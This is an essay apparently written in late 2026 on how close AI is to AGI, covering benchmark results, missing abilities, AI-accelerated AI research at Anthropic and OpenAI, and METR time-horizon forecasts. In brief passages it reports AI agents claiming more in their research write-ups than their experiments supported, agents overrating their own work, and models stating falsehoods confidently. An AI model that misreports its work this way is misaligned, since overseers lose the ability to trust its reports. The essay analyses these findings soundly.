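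Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5 percent when version 2.0 came out on 27 October. Two weeks later, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, up from Fable 5.1's 32.4 percent. Cognition finds that models struggle to work out what the user wants, respect unstated limits, and foresee the long-term effects of a change.

Claude Opus 5 scored very differently on two other programming tests. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 changes that the company's engineers had made, nearly all to one enormous private codebase. The best agent, running on Opus 5, completed 62 of them in at least one of three tries, as judged by automatic tests. On a benchmark from researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities, Opus 5 met every requirement in only 18.3 percent of 273 tasks, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). GPT-6 Astra did best, with 26.4 percent.

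This is partly because the Alibaba team chose requests that had given users trouble with AI tools. But the team also checked whether Astra had done everything the user asked, which is a stricter standard than passing tests. Tasks had about 8.5 requirements each, and Astra met 69.9 percent of requirements on average. If it had missed them at random, it would have completed only about 5 percent of the tasks (0.699^8.5), so its failures must cluster, with some tasks entirely right and others wrong in several ways. That is better for users than a few mistakes in every task, provided they can tell which tasks went wrong.

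### Driving and robots

LeCun also complained about how much experience machines need. Teenagers learn to drive in 20 hours, he said, while cars with what he put at billions of hours of training data still can't drive themselves everywhere. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. NDTV collected some of the replies, including one that the teenager "had 17 years of training" and another that self-driving cars already carry paying customers and drive better than people.

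The first reply is fair, because a learner driver already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. But seventeen years contain only about 100,000 waking hours. If LeCun's figure of billions of hours is right, the cars have had at least ten thousand times as much experience, all of it on the road. Evolution could partly explain why people learn to drive so quickly, as in Erdil's explanation of Moravec's paradox, but the machines would still be slower to learn.

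The second reply shows that the level LeCun chose is very demanding. A robotaxi that is safe in the cities it serves is useful even if it can't drive on a snowy mountain track, which many people can't do either. But robotaxis are weak evidence about AGI because they run on systems built for driving. The Riemann proof came from a language model, so it is more relevant to ask whether such a model can control a body.

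Models have recently become much better at controlling simulated robots. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. On another simulated test, RoboDojo Sim, Anthropic reports scores of 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1 and 64.9 percent for Fable 5.2. Success may come more slowly with real robots, which, unlike simulated ones, can't retry thousands of times without breaking anything. These results bear on AGI only if its definition includes physical skills.

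### The abilities said to be missing

Current AI models are worse than people at **continual learning**. The numbers that training adjusts in a model stay fixed once training ends. The model can use the text in front of it, but it loses that text when the session closes. An employee who works out on Monday how a client likes their invoices still knows it on Tuesday, whereas a model has to find and read a note. Developers could keep training the model on each day's work, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier.

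In October 2025, AI Frontiers called continual learning the only major gap that would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. It quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggesting that developers could train models specifically to learn from the text in front of them, or even update their weights during a conversation.

Retained reasoning and summaries were enough for Astra to learn a game in ARC-AGI-3 over hundreds of moves. It kept track of the games in a compressed shorthand of its own, and when it could also run code, it built small software libraries for particular games. Learning a job this way is harder, because much of what people learn at work is difficult to put into words, and the system has to choose what to leave out of a summary before it is clear what will matter.

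**Learning from few examples.** AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top rank at the video game StarCraft II, had far more practice than any human champion. It first learned from 971,000 games that people had played, which at ten minutes each is more than 18 years of continuous play. It then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years.

Astra, by contrast, learned the ARC-AGI-3 games with less experience of them than most people needed. The two results are compatible because Astra's developers had already trained it on an enormous amount of data. Current models can learn a new task quickly, but they may have needed far more experience than a person to become quick learners. By Chollet's definition, that prior experience counts against them. An employer would mostly care about how fast the model learns the job.

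Current systems are worse than people at visual understanding. Text is made from a limited set of fragments, so a model can give a probability to every possible next one. It can't do this for video because there are far too many possible next frames to list, and a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. This makes it harder for a model to learn how the world behaves by predicting what comes next.

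AI Frontiers offers evidence that some apparent reasoning failures come from poor visual perception. On a visual intelligence test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text. Enlarging the ARC puzzles without changing their logic also lowered scores sharply, though a person would hardly notice the difference. On a set of spatial problems where people average 88.9 percent, GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent in 2025. Models performed close to chance when judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

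Current systems are worse than people at carrying out long plans reliably. Making a sandwich includes fetching the bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. People move between these levels easily and change the plan when something gets in the way. A model can write such a plan, but small errors build up as it carries the plan out. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and nothing corrects mistakes, a 100-step task succeeds 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. A model that seems unable to plan may therefore just be slightly unreliable at each step.

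In some work, AI agents complete a smaller share of longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 percent, so the completion rate rose by a larger factor for the longer tasks.

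An agent that notices its own mistakes can keep them from compounding, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, so it added a critic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models proved economically disappointing, the reason would be reliability, because users would still have to double-check everything. Models also state falsehoods with confidence. TNW reports that on one knowledge test this rate fell from 92 percent for Astra's predecessor to 51 percent for Astra, a large improvement that still leaves users with a lot to check.

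### Engineering or new science

People disagree mostly about what it would take to give AI systems these abilities. In AI Frontiers, Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott, with input from Hendrycks, argue that nearly all of them need only the kind of engineering that AI companies already do. They treat rising scores as a sign that known methods are working.

Some sceptics think that continual learning, planning at several levels, learning from video, learning from few examples, generalisation and reliability are all unsolved problems of basic science, and that language models have made no real progress on any of them. If the sceptics are right, nobody can use higher benchmark scores to judge how far away AGI is, or predict when researchers will make discoveries that no one understands yet.

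The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the sceptics' view, that current systems cannot generalise at all. Systems learned dozens of private games designed to be unlike the public ones, and their scores on freelance projects they had never seen rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. The sceptics' case is still strong for continual learning, where models have improved by storing and summarising text rather than by learning as people do. If those workarounds prove good enough for most jobs, continual learning could remain an unsolved scientific problem without delaying AGI in the economic sense.

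### One weakness or several

If the weaknesses have a common cause, one advance might remove most of them. In a small example of this, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed bad at exploring and planning on ARC-AGI-3, but much of the trouble was that it kept losing its memory. Weak visual perception could also cause many different failures. Mazeika and colleagues found that many freelance projects failed because agents couldn't check their own work in architecture, game development and web development, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out.

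Anthropic's comparison of recent models allows a rough test. The figures are percentages:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9 | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Maintainers' code (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 |
| Simulated robotics (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6 | 64.9 | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8 | 73.4 | 64.4 | 71.0 |
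| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.5 |

Fable 5.2 improved on its predecessor in every row, and by a lot in most of them, as one would expect if the weaknesses were connected. The other two models fit that explanation less well. Astra reads charts almost as well as Fable 5.2, and Opus 5.5 operates a computer almost as well, but each succeeds on only half as many freelance projects. Chart reading therefore can't explain Astra's lower success rate, nor can computer use explain Opus 5.5's. Either some further ability must matter, perhaps the persistence to keep checking and revising a large piece of work, or freelance work needs several abilities at once and a model fails if it lacks any of them.

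The second possibility would also explain why progress looks so sudden. If a project needs five abilities and a model has a 50 percent chance of having each one, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If each chance rises to 84 percent, it succeeds about 42 percent of the time, even though none of the individual chances has doubled. These numbers are illustrative, but the two success rates happen to match the index's first and latest results.

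### Training for the test

Developers know which benchmarks people watch, so a fast rise in scores may come from training for the test. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train on the reasoning that worked. Little in the real test is then new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3 once referred to colours by the numbers that ARC puzzles use for them, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

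ARC Prize's *Results* also shows that success on one of these tests can carry over poorly to the next. On ARC-AGI-2, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44 percent. Differences in setup may account for some of the gap between their ARC-AGI-3 scores.

A new version of FrontierCode had a similar effect. Six models that scored between 47.0 and 54.6 percent on version 1.1 scored between 23.9 and 45.5 percent on version 2.0. The new version's larger tasks would lower weaker models' scores more even if nobody had trained for the old test. But SWE-2 dropped from third place to last, which suggests that its earlier score overstated its ability.

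Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 did not carry over to Artificial Analysis's general index, which combines many tests. TNW reports that Astra only equalled the model it replaced on that index. After OpenAI changed five published scores, two Stanford researchers accused it of "benchmaxxing", by which they meant re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. Others thought the changes were ordinary last-minute corrections.

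Targeted training can't be the full explanation, though. An agent solved nearly all of the tasks taken from Snowflake's code, even though that code is private. All but 10 of the freelance projects are private too, and people judge the results. A developer could train a model on similar freelance jobs, but that would matter less than it does for puzzles, because nobody needs the ARC games solved and a score on them is interesting only as a sign of something else. If training on floor plans makes a model good at floor plans it has never seen, it can do that part of an architect's job. Wang would call this practice, and his third step allows for it.

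### Work that the tests leave out

Steve Newman has stressed how little anyone knows about what people do at work, so tests may miss part of the gap between AI and people. The Remote Labor Index, the broadest of the tests above, covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. It excludes work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, work in a team, such as managing a project, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's place in search results.

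The projects that remained all come with a written brief. Before anyone writes a brief, someone has to notice a problem, decide that it is worth paying to solve and work out roughly what the solution should look like. In many jobs this earlier work is the harder part, and it often happens in conversations that nobody records. Cognition's complaint that models miss unstated constraints suggests they are weak at this work, but no one has measured how weak. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could score 100 percent on their index and still do worse than people at the kinds of work it excludes.

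## Whether AI that does mathematics can speed up AI research

The fourth step of Wang's argument is that developers can soon supply what current systems lack. He is confident of this mainly because he expects AI to take over AI research, a field he considers easier than the Riemann hypothesis. If he is right, even a wide gap between current AI and general intelligence could close quickly, because research would speed up as AI improved.

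### How the loop works

Developers usually improve a model by thinking of a change, writing the code for it, and training small models with and without it. They then train the next frontier model in one large run that combines the changes that helped. A feedback loop begins when that model does some of the work on its successor. *When AI builds itself* describes how work at Anthropic has changed. Employees at first wrote all the code themselves, then copied snippets from chatbots, and later let agents edit whole files. Agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", which the company dates "20XX?", models build and train their successors. Only that stage is recursive self-improvement in the full sense, but AI can speed up research well before it.

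Faster research doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the easy improvements come first. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, each improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before. The second then takes 9.6 months (12 × 1.2 / 1.5) and the third 7.7. If each improvement takes 1.8 times as much work instead, the second takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3, even though research keeps getting faster. In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed whether the feedback between better AI and faster research could be strong enough to sustain itself.

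Mathematics can contribute to this loop directly. Training a model consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, so a practical version of OpenAI's October result on that operation would reduce the computation needed for every experiment. In 2024 people turned a technique from linear algebra into a training method called Muon, which cut the time of a standard small training run from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. But theorems seldom predict whether a change will improve a model, so researchers have to test it. AI research can therefore borrow from mathematics mainly the habit of trying many ideas and discarding the failures, and how well that works depends on the quality of the feedback.

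### Which parts of AI research resemble mathematics

Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. A coarser division is enough for a comparison with mathematics. The percentages for coding and experiments are OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete such tasks on their own.

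| Part of the work | Does it resemble proving theorems? | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Closely, where automatic tests exist | 25 percent, for code that runs finished models |
| Running experiments | Partly, since many faults show up quickly | 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them |
| Choosing what to try | Very little, since a choice may take months to prove good or bad | People still make most of the important choices |
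| Inventing methods | Partly, since a training run can score a method, but slowly and at a cost | At best 15 percent of a human method's gain, in a test by Epoch AI |
| Waiting for computation | Not at all | Depends on chips and on how efficiently researchers use them |

The coding figure is surprisingly low, since code is the part of the work most like mathematics. Agents do far better at watching training runs, which takes no deep reasoning. The tasks probably differ in difficulty as well as in kind, and researchers choose which ones to delegate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in which tasks researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March.

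OpenAI also asked its researchers where the ideas behind its recent models came from. Those who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central and said models had helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with spotting key insights. Another said the main idea was a person's but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

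According to Infobae, some of OpenAI's researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that someone has to check closely before using it on a larger scale. Gowers similarly complained that models can't tell whether an approach to a theorem is making progress. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep having better ideas than AI for long, and the change between two models released two months apart gives some reason for that view.

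### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how much AI already speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. For eleven weeks METR staff studied Anthropic's records on training, computing, hiring and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

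METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the scores of newer, unreleased models rule this out.

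The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the test tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

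METR also used interviews and internal data to reach an overall judgement. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks. METR had thought beforehand a clear acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power.

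AI's share of this acceleration is harder to estimate. METR was confident that training computation had not started growing faster. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, then on the simplest reading the company would have moved 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. That would make AI's contribution large, but the 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

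METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would hold progress back over the next 12 months. This supports Wang's fourth step more directly than any evidence from mathematics does. But METR changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final view. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

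Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be true, but outsiders can't test the rival explanations without the redacted evidence.

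Anthropic itself had been more cautious, telling the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version of this account was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

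Anthropic is one company and may be unusual. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR therefore mainly measured people doing research faster with AI's help. That could close the gap sooner, but AI is not yet replacing the researchers, as Wang expects it to.

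### Why a twelvefold speed-up need not mean twelvefold progress

Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gathered these numbers partly from informal Slack polls and considered them very loose evidence.

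People are poor judges of how much AI tools speed up their own work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Afterwards they believed that the tools had cut their time by 20 percent, but tasks had taken 19 percent longer with them. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but programmers may still misjudge their own speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse.

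Even if the twelvefold figure were exact, progress would not necessarily speed up twelvefold. Suppose an experiment takes ten days: five for a researcher to write the code and study the results, and five for the computers to train the model. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast, the researcher's part takes about 0.4 days, but training still takes five. The experiment then takes about 5.4 days, so the work goes about 1.85 times as fast. Even if the researcher's part took no time at all, training would still take five days, so the work could go at most twice as fast.

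That is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, but the match is a coincidence, since nobody has published how the company's work divides. The example is also too strict in one respect, because a researcher waiting for one experiment can prepare another, so a company with spare computers can run many at once. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. Progress is then limited by the supply of computers rather than people's time, and after that by how many of the extra ideas are good.

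The growth in Anthropic's code raises the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several standard economic models to conclude that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. In one model, output is the geometric mean of code and everything else, so eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

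The conclusion depends on each line of code being as useful as before. Models may write longer programs for the same job, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. In a discussion of the post, one commenter said AI had let a team test more product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before. Another calculated that if coding had taken half the time and every line needed a fixed amount of other work to be useful, the output of useful code could at most double, however fast the agents were. An eightfold rise would then mean that much of the code was waste or that coding had taken far more than half the time.

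At OpenAI, too, effort has grown faster than results. Infobae reports that the average researcher there ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agents per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI's models have improved quickly, but nothing suggests that they are improving 11 times as fast. Earlier in the year, *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of only about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. That estimate came before the models described in the latest reports, so the effect has probably grown a great deal since.

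### Research without a human partner

To improve AI without human researchers, AI would have to do more than help them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI agents can invent a training method as good as one recently published by people. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents had not seen it, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both agents claimed more in their write-ups than their experiments supported.

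This doesn't fit well with the view that AI will soon master whatever people can test, because the agents could test their methods. The problem may be the price of each experiment. If each one costs $20, a budget of $5,000 pays for 250, fewer than half the number of ideas Claude discarded in August while working on the zeros of the zeta function. A model that relies on making many attempts does much worse when every failure costs money. Developers could increase the budget or make the experiments smaller, but methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones.

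Epoch AI also set a hard standard by comparing the agents with a successful published method. Most human researchers trying to improve training in the same few days would have fallen well short of it too. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weak evidence that AI can invent such methods. The comparison used only one method, which is a small sample.

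Most evaluations of AI research use narrow tasks that a program can check, and agents have been doing well on those, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues used a different test in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two good unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results.

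Two papers cannot settle much, and an author who has spent months on a question may judge different answers harshly. But the result fits what OpenAI's researchers said about their agents, that engineering was no longer the obstacle but the agents lacked the judgement to turn it into good research. Both tests used models that are now several months old, which is a long time at the current pace. They show that AI could not do this work alone in the summer of 2026, though METR estimated that it was already making people much faster at it.

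### Pretraining as a route to other abilities

Pretraining is one part of AI research that has an exact score. Researchers use a model's loss to measure how well it predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, which is the same as if it were always choosing between four equally likely options.

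The usual scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as developers use more computation. If every tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 0.9, the loss falls from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81, and each drop is smaller than the last. Steady growth in computation should therefore bring slower and slower gains, so faster progress would need better methods, which AI could help to find.

The loop in Wang's argument needs a measure of success at every step, and nobody has a reliable one for work such as editing prose. Pretraining offers a way around this problem because a computer can measure loss exactly, and lower loss tends to improve many abilities at once, including some that nobody knows how to score. Yin and colleagues' results also suggested that much of a model's ability comes from pretraining.

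Lower loss would not by itself give a model continual learning, because a model can predict text very well and still retain nothing from a session after it ends. Lower loss may also do less to improve abilities that people rarely record in writing, such as noticing that a colleague has misunderstood the plan.

### What would show that the loop reaches further

METR said that it might be overestimating the acceleration, partly because its index focuses on checkable tasks. Epoch AI similarly warned that the earlier speed-up, which followed the first reasoning models in 2024, may have been smaller on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is encouraging for Wang, since people judge those freelance projects. But the index began only in October 2025, when Anthropic's acceleration also began, so there is no earlier trend to compare the rise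 with.

A better test would track AI models for several years on the same kinds of work that can't be checked automatically, such as editing, teaching and managing a project, with human judges who didn't know which model had produced the work. If progress in these areas sped up along with progress in mathematics and code, the feedback loop would be improving those abilities too. If their scores kept rising at the old rate while the benchmark index rose faster, AI would mostly be speeding up progress in the kinds of work it already does well.

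Researchers could also repeat Kirgis and colleagues' test with current models and many more papers. If the original authors accepted the agents' work, that would show that agents can choose a worthwhile line of research as well as carry it out. The most direct evidence would be a method, invented largely by AI itself, that removed one of the weaknesses people have failed to fix. For example, AI might find a way for a model to keep learning from each day's work without damaging what it already knew, and still be better at an unfamiliar job six months later.

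## How forecasts of AGI are made and how far one result should move them

In AI, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. The most informative timelines spread probability over many dates. In August 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 10 percent chance that an "automated coder" would arrive by June 2027, a 50 percent chance by January 2030 and a 90 percent chance by October 2070. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it for coding. Quoting only the median would leave out the 10 percent chance Lifland gave to a wait of more than 44 years.

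A forecast date also means little unless the forecaster says what will happen then. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that people use "timelines" to mean when AI will gain particular abilities, when it will affect the physical world, or when human decisions will no longer change the outcome. A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and to meet most economic definitions of AGI years later.

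Forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by extending trends, modelling how AI speeds up research, surveying experts, watching markets and forecasting sites, or reasoning from what they think current systems lack. Many combine several of these methods.

### Extending a trend

Forecasters most often use the trend in METR's time horizons. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers fit a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent on the curve.

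In METR's early data the curve was close to *p* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the task and *h* the horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80 percent of 15-minute tasks. Epoch AI made a rough extrapolation from the same formula and found that such a model would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 36 seconds. So a model with a long horizon at 50 percent can still fail often on quite short tasks.

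A model that completes tasks of a given length half the time may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of an hour and a half to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, but how much depends on the start date used. With an enlarged set of 228 tasks, introduced in January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new and harder tasks. They put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in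 November, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Getting from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 2.6 doublings, and to a working year of 2,000 hours about 6.2. The table shows how long each would take at the newest and original rates.

| Time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | About 9.5 months | About 18 months |
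| One working year (2,000 hours) | About 22 months | About 43 months |

At the faster rate, models would reach a working year in autumn 2028, and at the slower rate in mid-2030. The calculation assumes that the causes of the recent doublings will continue, including growth in computing power and in training on checkable tasks. Progress could be faster than this if AI speeds up research further, or slower if developers run short of money or chips.

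People can also go wrong by reacting too strongly to the newest point in a trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. A few weeks later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. Cotra then wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her January forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. The estimate that prompted her revision was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, had warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy." November's figure of 27 hours is far closer to her first forecast, although the comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

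### Criticisms of the time horizon

Nearly all of METR's original tasks came from software work, and a program could score all of them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists further differences from real jobs, most of which METR had itself acknowledged. The tasks involve no other people or agents, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment changes only when the AI changes it. METR had also rated its tasks for "messiness", and at the time no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result.

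Those models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble with messy work. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. METR's November update included some open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

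Witkin's other main complaint is about the human times. For the 97 tasks that made up most of the original range, METR had 286 successful human attempts, about three per task, mostly by professional contacts of its staff. METR paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks encouraged them to work slowly. But it also paid bonuses for speed, and Epoch AI worried that the payments encouraged people to guess quickly or give up. The data are thinnest for long tasks. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

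These weaknesses affect forecasts less than they affect the horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by just over four months. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

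A larger problem is that horizons in real work may be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates them from figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. By his calculation, horizons based on benchmarks at 80 percent success are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. If real horizons double as fast as METR's, a gap of that size delays every forecast date by about a year and a half. Naam thinks they grow much more slowly, which would make the delay longer each year.

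OpenAI's figures for 50 percent success are less discouraging. Its agents' success rates on research tasks in October imply a horizon of around three hours, far short of 27 hours, but the agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of the tasks they could do at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had become better at choosing what to delegate.

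METR accepts many of these criticisms. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, or even do what an experienced employee does in eight hours. The right comparison is a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several powers of ten, though it has found similar exponential growth in other fields. Critics such as Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, object that 50 percent is far too low a standard. METR replies that the 80 percent horizon has grown at a very similar rate. It does not publish a 99 percent horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

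Nobody knows which horizon would amount to AGI, so no reply from METR can settle that question. In *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts, 2025), Steve Newman wrote that METR's study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts but otherwise showed little about AGI. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite horizon corresponds even to an automated coder.

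Cotra gives a reason to think the number might be fairly low. An hour of debugging is hard to split between people because each step depends on the last. A year-long project nearly always consists of smaller pieces, just as a test of a hundred simple sums is really a hundred short tasks. AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to manage software projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a long project also rely on an understanding of the whole that isn't in the written plan. Chess programs had long horizons by this kind of measure decades ago, so even an unlimited horizon in software would not show that an AI has general intelligence.

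### Modelling the automation of research

The AI Futures Project tries to model what happens when AI begins to speed up the research that produces it, which a trend line does not show. Its model estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better methods) developers need before AI can take over coding. It then simulates the loop in which AI helps to find better methods, which produce better AI.

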